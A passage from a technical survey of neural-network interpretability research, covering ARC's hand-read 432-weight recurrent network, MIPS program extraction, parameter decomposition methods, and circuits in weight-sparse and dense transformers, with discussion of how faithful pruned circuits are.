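- neuron 6: ReLU(n₂ − x)
- neuron 1: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the maximum of all the numbers so far, with the latest number subtracted from it. Neuron 6 starts from n₂, which did not yet include the previous number, so it holds the maximum of all the numbers except the previous one, also with the latest number subtracted.

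Neuron 1 subtracts the new x from a leave-one-out maximum and applies ReLU. It computes that maximum from the previous values of four neurons. Before the step, n₂ + n₄ is the full maximum and n₇ is the full maximum minus the last number read, so n₂ + n₄ − n₇ equals that last number. Adding n₆, which is the leave-one-out maximum minus the same number, gives the leave-one-out maximum. After the step, the omitted number is two places before the latest one.

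With exact versions of these weights, the list 4, 7, 2, 1 gives:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Omitting a number from the list lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the last row, neuron 7 is 7 − 1 = 6. Neuron 6 omits the 2 and is also 6, so the 2 is not the largest number. Neuron 1 omits the 7 and is only 4 − 1 = 3, so the 7 is the largest number and the second-largest is 3 lower.

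These five neurons can be read one after another because their weights are sparse. Neurons 2 and 4 depend only on each other, neurons 6 and 7 depend only on neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 1 depends only on the other four. At the end of a ten-number list, the five neurons provide maxima that omit the tenth, ninth and eighth numbers, but nothing comparable for the first seven. Most of the other eleven neurons are so densely connected that there is no obvious place to start reading them.

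### Why a better network is not an explanation

ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network extends this pattern to all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is weak evidence of how the trained network works, because the trained network has only 16 neurons and cannot use as many for each of these features.

The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of lists and the hand-built one on 1%, so on at least 3.7% of lists only the trained network is wrong. An account of how the hand-built network works can't explain those errors.

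The leave-one-out maxima are also not enough to determine the position of the second-largest number. The lists (5, 3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 3, 0) both have leave-one-out maxima of 3, 5, 5 and 5, but the second-largest number is in position 1 in the first list and position 2 in the second. Any network that solves the task must therefore also store some information about where the second-largest number was, and the five neurons do not explain how the trained network does this.

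Another obstacle is that all the formulas for the trained neurons are approximate. Neuron 1 combines the values of four other neurons, each slightly different from what its formula gives, and the differences matter more in neurons with more complex inputs. These errors may determine which lists the network gets wrong, so an estimate of its accuracy would have to track them, which ARC has not done.

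ARC has therefore set the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The 95.3% figure is already public, so a single good estimate proves little. ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. A better test, which needs more computation, would average over networks trained from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five more with the same architecture. ARC would regard success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough.

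### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers of the post have made progress on the 432-weight network. One of them, in a reply to ARC, modelled the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 (the weighted sum W·h, before the new number enters) as

a·M + b·max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and the coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these inputs, though closer to 95% for some subsets.

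This fits well with ARC's reading. The recurrent input to neuron 6 is the maximum of the numbers before the last one, which is S if the last number was the largest and M otherwise. For neuron 7 it is always M. The reader's formula includes both as special cases and adds neuron 8, which ARC had not explained. But the reader obtained the coefficients by fitting them to activations, only partly understood how the weights produce them, and had not examined the other dense neurons. The reader also did not yet know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

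The other reader, Martin Keane, set every number in a list to zero except the largest two, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. On these simpler lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. The spiral has almost the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A shift in the hidden state, about a quarter the size of the main signal, distinguishes the two orders and moves the score from one position to the other.

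Unlike the five tidy neurons, this mechanism is spread over the whole network. Keane found that removing almost any neuron sharply lowered the accuracy, so the eleven dense neurons are probably not leftovers, although an ablation can't show what each one contributes.

Another commenter asked for a mechanistic estimate that would deduce these patterns from the weights, so Keane examined the ReLUs. After a large number arrives, the set of active neurons changes in a fairly stable sequence. Given that sequence, every remaining step is linear, and the steps combine into a single matrix that carries the hidden state to the end of the list. There are 90 such matrices, one for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix measures how much it can amplify a pattern. This eigenvalue has a size between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it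 comes second. The effect on the scores is simple in both cases. Three independent patterns explain 94% to 98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and a single pattern explains 87% to 93% when it comes second.

Ninety matrices are far easier to handle than the network's full set of linear regions, but they describe lists with two nonzero numbers, on which the network makes no mistakes. The mistakes relevant to the challenge arise when the other eight numbers interfere. An accuracy estimate of 100% from the simplified lists would be off by 4.7 percentage points, which is about the typical error from sampling 20 random lists. Neither reader's work meets the challenge yet, but Keane's suggests a way to divide it: first describe the signal from the two largest numbers, then estimate how often the others disrupt it.

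In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC estimated average outputs more efficiently than sampling for a different kind of network, one with several layers and random, untrained weights. The method, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output can be calculated without samples as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method starts from such normal approximations and then tracks the most important deviations from them.

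For a fixed depth and error, and within a certain range of error sizes, the time mechanistic estimation takes grows in proportion to a layer's width, while the time for sampling grows with the square of the width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They were often slower in practice because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware. They did especially well on rare events, sometimes estimating a probability to within 30% when it was a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation.

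This does not meet the AlgZoo challenge either, because the approximation relies on wide layers with random weights, and the 432-weight network is narrow, recurrent and trained. Training can make particular higher-order deviations important, such as the exact cancellation that lets neuron 1 recover a leave-one-out maximum, and researchers would have to specify which deviations the method should track.

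ARC proposes to collect that information during training by updating an explanation with every gradient step. The group conjectures that, given the training history, some mechanistic estimate can match any other way of estimating a network's performance. So far, its analyses of the AlgZoo networks use only the finished weights. ARC trained these networks with a small amount of weight decay but has not compared them with networks trained without it, so nobody knows whether weight decay is why five of the 16 neurons have so few strong connections.

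## Automatic recovery of programs and components from weights

ARC and its readers understood parts of the AlgZoo networks by noticing patterns in the weights or activations. Researchers have tried to automate this step by converting small recurrent networks into computer programs and by splitting a network's weights into simple components that people can examine one at a time.

### From a recurrent network to a program

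Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and turns it into Python code without human help. The network updates its hidden state h with each input x and then computes an output y:

new h = f(h, x) and y = g(h)

Here f and g are themselves small networks with one to three layers.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task. It ranks about 75 million combinations of hidden-state size, width and depth, giving priority to fewer layers. It moves up the ranking, training five networks at each size it tries, until one gets every test example right. It then searches back through the ranking for a smaller network that also works.

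The weights of this network usually look random, partly because the same hidden state can be written in many coordinate systems. Suppose f(h, x) = W·h + V·x + b, and g starts by computing U·h + c. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W, V, b and U with A·W·A⁻¹, A·V, A·b and U·A⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. This gives much more freedom than rescaling and reordering neurons. Any invertible A works because the last layer of f is linear, whereas in ARC's networks ReLU acts directly on the hidden state.

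MIPS uses this freedom to make W as close to diagonal as possible, so that the hidden values affect each other as little as possible. It then simplifies V, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without these steps, the code for a network that adds the last five numbers had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates that mixed them. With the steps, each variable passed its value to the next, and the output was their sum.

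MIPS next converts the hidden states into integers or bits. For integers, it assumes that the states lie on a regular grid, which may be stretched or slanted. For example, if a single hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can be written as 0.2 + 1.5k, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. For bits, it looks for 2, 4, 8 or more clusters, tries every way of labelling them with strings of bits, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. The number of possible labellings grows quickly, from 24 for four clusters to about 21 trillion for 16.

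The network is now a lookup table that gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input, much like the automata that researchers extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s. MIPS looks for a formula that reproduces the table. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and then every formula of up to six symbols from a fixed list of operations. For bits, it writes out several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest.

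### Binary addition from clusters to code

In one task, the network reads two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the lowest digits, and outputs the digits of their sum. The roughly 10,000 hidden states that the group recorded formed four tight clusters, so two bits are enough to describe them. Call these bits a and b, and the two new digits c and d. In the labelling that MIPS chose, the next state depends only on how many of b, c and d are 1:

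| b + c + d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The new a is the parity of the three bits, and the new b is 1 if at least two of them are 1. MIPS wrote this as

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = (b + c + d > 1)

with a as the output. This is the method taught in schools, with b as the carry. To add 3 and 1, the program reads (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) and outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with the lowest digit first.

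Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to show that the code adds any two binary numbers. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still fail on untested inputs. The program also does not explain how the ReLU neurons inside f compute a parity. The first reading of modular addition had a similar gap.

### Where extraction failed

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 when asked to write the code. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, and its conditions were unequal. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts, each based on an example ten items long, while MIPS trained its networks on batches of 4,096 sequences for at least 10,000 steps. The group had also discarded every task that its recurrent networks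 could not learn perfectly, so 32 out of 62 is MIPS's success rate only on tasks for which a perfect network was found.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Some hidden states were too noisy to convert cleanly, so the lookup table contained a few wrong integers and no simple formula fit it exactly. This happened when the network had to subtract the size of the previous number from the size of the current one. In other tasks, such as reporting the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities, which do not form a finite set of states.

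MIPS also failed to extract a running maximum, possibly because of the six-symbol limit. Its operations include absolute value but not maximum, and even twice the maximum, a + x + |a − x|, takes eight symbols. ARC later read a running maximum by hand from two neurons of its 432-weight network. MIPS couldn't be applied directly to that network, because the inputs are real numbers and the hidden states vary continuously.

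The group suggested extending the method to transformers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites their work and studies the attention layers, which select the information a transformer uses.

### Training a network to be readable

Extraction is easier if training produces a simple graph. One programmer trained small recurrent networks on logic tasks, using an activation function that lets a single neuron compute operations such as "the two inputs are equal". Training penalized every weight clearly different from zero by almost the same amount, so the penalty roughly counted nonzero weights, like Nakhleh and Nowak's penalties with p near 0. After training, a script removed weights near zero as long as the network's answers stayed correct. Most networks lost over 90% of their weights.

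One network had to repeat −1, −1, 1 forever. The programmer expected a loop of three stored values, but the pruned graph had only two, which start as true and false. At each step the network outputs the second value and then updates both:

new first = (first equals second)

new second = not first

The pair goes from (true, false) to (false, false) to (true, true) and back to (true, false), so the outputs are false, false, true. The graph is easy to read partly because each neuron can implement a whole logic gate, which an ordinary ReLU neuron often can't.

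### Splitting the weights into components

MIPS replaces the weights with a program. Parameter decomposition instead keeps the weights and writes the full list of them, θ, as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each component P is a list as long as the network's full list of weights, so it can include parts of many neurons and layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The simplest nonzero weight matrices have rank one, which means that each responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output.

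The group's first test was a network that squeezes five inputs into two hidden values and tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

W has one column for each of the five inputs, and training often arranges these columns like the corners of a pentagon. If each column has length 1, an input of 1 also adds 0.31 to the output of each of its two neighbours, and a small negative bias can remove this extra amount. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works as long as few inputs are nonzero at once. When only the third input is nonzero, the network needs only the third column, so the five columns are the natural components. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would find at most two components.

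Braun's group called its method attribution-based parameter decomposition. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the average squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + …
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original network's output and the output using only the k components that seem to matter most for that input. The method estimates how much each one matters from gradients.
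- **Simplicity:** the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of those k components, with p between 0 and 1. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, so this favours low rank, just as a similar penalty on slope changes favours few kinks.

On the five-input network, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. On a larger version with 40 inputs and ten hidden values, they were about 6% too short.

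A second test network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs. The method found a component for each input. Deleting half of the other components usually changed the output little, but some components also carried part of the computation for a second input. This mixing was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers. The method was also sensitive to k, which a researcher would not normally know in advance, and every component took as much memory as the whole network.

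### Random masks instead of gradients

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a small network for each piece to predict its importance g, from 0 to 1, for the current input. They then multiplied the piece by a random number m:

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

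A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can keep any share of its strength. The new objective is

loss = faithfulness + β₁·(change in output with all layers masked) + β₂·(change in output with one layer masked at a time) + β₃·(sum of g^p)

The last term pushes every g towards 0, and the middle two resist when weakening a piece would change the output.

The random masks make this a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so both could appear unnecessary. Random masks often weaken one more than the other, which changes the output and shows that the pieces affect it.

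On the superposition networks, the method recovered the directions correctly to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 3%. It also worked when Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an extra matrix that passes the hidden values on unchanged, which the attribution-based method could not handle. But results on networks with two or three layers of neurons depended on the random seed. The researchers also grouped the pieces into larger components by eye, which they could do only because they expected a particular answer.

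### A test network that was not what it seemed

The two methods gave different results for the output weights of the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. The attribution-based method split them into about one component per input. The random-mask method produced 50 pieces that were almost always needed together, in effect one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the attribution-based result was wrong because k was poorly chosen. But they had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so this was not a test against a known mechanism.

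It then turned out that the network had gained its advantage in an unexpected way. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced it to a side effect of the architecture. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so the copy of x that reaches the output is a little mixed. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this mixing, and their actual target is

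ReLU(x) + M·x

where the matrix M describes the correction. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average loss of 0.083 per active input. With M set to zero, trained networks did no better than this on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing also fell back to that level as soon as the group continued its training without it.

This makes the network poor evidence that the methods can separate more nonlinear functions than a network has neurons, but it doesn't show that either method split the weights incorrectly. Braun and colleagues had themselves suspected that the network might not be a standard case of computation in superposition.

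*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) offers a better test case by changing the training loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of 1 is as bad as 100 errors of 0.1, but under the fourth power it is as bad as 10,000 of them, so ignoring half the functions becomes a much worse solution. The trained network gives each input its own sparse binary pattern of neurons, and the output weights approximately undo this code. Researchers could now test whether decomposition methods recover the code.

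### Decomposing language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied random masks to a two-layer transformer. It also applied them to GPT-2 small, an older language model, but only on two sentences about athletes. The paper warns that when a decomposition covers only a small part of what a network does, the unused pieces can learn a new computation. The resulting circuit may be smaller and produce the right output, but it no longer describes the original network.

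*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. It used random masks as well as masks chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. It also penalised pieces that the model needs often, because one rank-one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. About 10,000 pieces were in use after the decomposition, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

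The model predicted text almost as well as the original when it used all the pieces, but with only the pieces the method marked as important, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant pieces also mattered in some combinations. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging mask, the output's divergence from the original was 0.8, and after 160 steps it was 25. The group argues that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, but the decomposition clearly misses some of what the model does. Still, the group understood some of the pieces well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

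Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone leave too many possible decompositions. They tie each piece to a pattern in the model's activations and train the pieces to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix. They tested this on one matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the adversarial method, which is no better than guessing. However, the new method does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand arbitrary deletions, so they can be easier to interpret but less faithful to the weights.

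### How the assumptions limit what each method can find

Program extraction assumes that the network has a finite set of states and follows a short rule. It succeeds only if the extracted code is right on every test example. The networks were tiny, with hidden states of at most 81 values. Parameter decomposition works on much larger networks but has no single test of success. Researchers can compare the components with the expected mechanism on toy networks, but on language models they have to weigh prediction loss, deletion tests and judgments about whether the components make sense.

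Neither method explains why training produced the weights. MIPS also chooses the network's size, so finding a small program in a small network is little evidence of what a larger one would have learned.

Minimising the number of components per input can also lead to the wrong description. In He and colleagues' network for adding modulo 23, the input weights split into 23 columns, one for each number, and any sum uses at most two of them. Splitting the same weights into cosine waves gives up to 22 rank-one components, and almost every sum uses all of them. A method that minimises components per input would therefore return the columns, although the waves, not the columns, explain how the network adds.

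## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained network in which almost every weight is nonzero. The alternative is to rule out most connections during training, so that fewer are left to interpret afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICML in 2026.

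### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each place in the list is called a channel, and most of the OpenAI models had 2,048 channels. Every layer reads from these channels and adds its output back to them, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

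Some layers contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current token's channels, and a key and a value from the channels of each token so far. The product of the query and a token's key is that token's score, which determines its share of the attention:

share = e^(token's score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far)

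The head multiplies each value by its token's share, adds up the results and writes the total to the current token's channels.

### Holding weights at zero

After each training update, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They lowered the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training, which made training easier, although some schedules that reached the final number within a few steps ended with a similar loss. They also tried to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons would stop working. In one of the finished models, about 99% of the weights were zero.

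Such a network should be easier to interpret. In a dense network, a concept can be spread over hundreds of channels, and a neuron then needs hundreds of weights to read it accurately. A neuron with only a few dozen connections can't do this, so the network performs better if the concept has its own channel. The group also made the activations sparse by setting all but the largest quarter to zero at many points in the network.

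The rule explains why so few weights are nonzero, but not why training kept these particular connections, since the group read its circuits from finished models.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model contains far more than any single task requires. Gao's group wrote 20 simple tasks, most of them a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They divided the model into nodes, such as single neurons, single query, key or value channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a shared channel. The search works as follows:

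1. Give each node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. A node with a positive number stays in the circuit.
2. Fix every other node at its average value over the training text.
3. Adjust these numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. The model's weights do not change.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a chosen task loss, after rescaling and shifting the model's final scores.

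An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so step 3 uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The results depended heavily on the search settings, and the group ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

### Closing a quoted string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit for matching these marks that has five shared channels, two neurons in the first layer, one query-key channel and one value channel.

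Two of the shared channels indicate which kind of quotation mark a token contains. One neuron combines them into a quote detector, which responds to either kind, and a second neuron combines them into a type classifier, which separates single from double. Several layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. The simplest wiring for this has nine connections: four from the quotation-mark channels to the neurons, two from the neurons to their own channels, two from those channels to the head's key and value, and one from the head to an output channel.

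As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the text so far is an opening double quotation mark and four other tokens. The detector is 1 at the quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, the classifier is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the query is always 5. The quotation mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 0.97, of the attention, and the head outputs 0.97. With a single quotation mark, it would output −0.97. A longer string lowers the quotation mark's share but does not change the sign, so the model can still choose the right ending.

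OpenAI tested the simplifying assumption that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value in the full model raised the loss on ordinary training text by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. OpenAI also reports that the circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and that deleting these few connections makes the model fail at the task.

The group used another circuit to predict an error in the full model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model stores the nesting depth as the size of a channel's activation and averages it over the text so far. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning, because the group tested the intact model on inputs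 chosen to make it fail. But this circuit is less tidy, since the six channels in the group's description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the nodes left out of the description have another 1,217.

### What the sparsity costs

At the same overall loss on text, circuits from sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those from dense models. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, because adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed provides more places to represent separate concepts. Training on more text lowered the overall loss but generally made the circuits larger.

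Gao's group could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered zeros prevent this. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the special training a downside that the group accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

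The group therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-type channel in the sparse model and applied the change to the dense model through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent quotation type in related ways. But they are poor evidence that ordinary dense models contain the same circuits, because the group had trained the sparse model to match the dense one.

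### Small circuits that the full model does not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several reasons to doubt that the full models used them.

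One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when", which a good model of English would not do. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she" was easier, taking about 10 nodes, but the nonsense result shows that finding a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

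The pruned parts could also behave differently from the originals. In one full model, an attention head attended mainly to the name when the model chose a pronoun. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every token, which worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive except on names. In another case, a node identified questions in the pruned model but not in the full one.

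The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can then choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first method or something like it. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they used the second method even though the full model wasn't relying on it.

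This can happen because removing nodes changes what the remaining ones do together. One node may raise the score for "when" after a female name while another cancels it, like the opposing pieces in parameter decomposition. If pruning removes only the second node, the first is no longer canceled and becomes part of how the nonsense circuit works. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and the search minimizes task loss, not the difference from the original model.

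Transformers also rescale each token's vector to a standard size before each layer. If a useful signal has size 1 in a vector of length 50, rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the signal to 0.02. If everything else were removed, the signal would stay at 1, fifty times as strong. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. This change made the larger model's circuits generalise better to names of the same gender but made the smaller model's generalise worse, so rescaling is only part of the problem.

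These results do not carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. That usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, even though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values from other texts, and their circuits did much worse on it.

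In the discussion under the post, a researcher on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and recommended removing subsets of nodes chosen either at random or to cause damage, as the newer decomposition methods do. Another reader objected to the comparison with earlier work, in which pruning found useful circuits even in networks with random weights. The reader argued that although someone who searches enough scrap metal will find a usable screw, we can still learn about a screw's purpose by examining it. I think this is right about sparse models in general, but the pruning test still doesn't distinguish parts that training produced from parts that the search happened to find.

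Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied that question without pruning. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

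| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The rest of the network stayed intact, so this comparison avoids the problem with pruned circuits. It supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it helps to compute. Even in OpenAI's model, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

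### Few neurons in ordinary language models

A dense model may also use only a few neurons for a given task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights and no special training for sparsity. In their main task, the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". The group measured how much higher the model scored the right verb than the wrong one, and then computed

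faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score with every neuron fixed at its average, and the circuit's score is the score with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If the circuit's own neurons are fixed instead, the same formula should give 0, because the rest of the network should not be able to do the task without them.

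About 200 neurons came close to both targets. Earlier studies had found much larger circuits partly because they examined a layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Examining the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence then made the circuits about as small as those found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features.

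Since Arora and colleagues did not change any weights, the sparsity in neurons must already have been in the model. But the connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. OpenAI's quotation circuit has few enough neurons and connections to fit in a small diagram. The agreement circuit also has few neurons relative to the size of the model, but it has too many connections to draw. These counts also leave out attention, which ran as usual.

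The team also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

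Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by influence instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss, so they had less opportunity to find an accidental circuit. But they still fixed all the other neurons at their averages, and the parameter-decomposition researcher who replied to Drori suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same problem, though he or she had not checked. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an even smaller agreement circuit in another dense model, Pythia-1b. It has one attention head and 18 neurons, about one in 6,000 of the neurons considered, and works almost as well as all of them. The search excluded the first layer's neurons at the subject because removing them damaged everything. The circuit therefore seems to carry information about singular and plural to the verb, while the excluded neurons may produce that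 information.

### Retraining a model to shrink a circuit

Deleting a dense model's smaller weights may not help when its circuits are too large to read. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in a vision transformer contained about a third as many weights after pruning removed 70% of the model's weights, and a ninth as many after it removed 90%. These reductions are close to what we would expect if pruning thinned every part of the model equally. The circuits did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights, and at the same level of faithfulness they were slightly larger than before.

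Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains a model to concentrate one task in fewer connections. The connections here are much coarser than single weights. Each one carries the whole output of an attention head or a layer of neurons to a later part of the model, and GPT-2 small has 2,041 of them. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the connections by their estimated effect on the task and cut the weakest 30%. A cut connection carries the activations from a similar prompt with a different answer.
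2. Train a small set of added weights so that the reduced model reproduces the original model's predictions. The original weights stay fixed.
3. Keep the cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and prediction of other text stays within 5% of its original quality. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Across four tasks and eight models with up to four billion weights, this method gave smaller circuits than the best method without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. A control that ran the same search without training the added weights gave larger circuits than the full method in 29 of 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the model rather than from searching it more carefully. Retraining without cutting any connections also did not concentrate the task in a smaller circuit.

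In a typical case, every connection in the condensed circuit was also in the larger circuit that the search found in the original model. The original model already had these pathways, and retraining let it do the task with fewer of them. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could compare circuits of equal size, the condensed circuit also predicted the original model's mistakes better than the circuit found without retraining.

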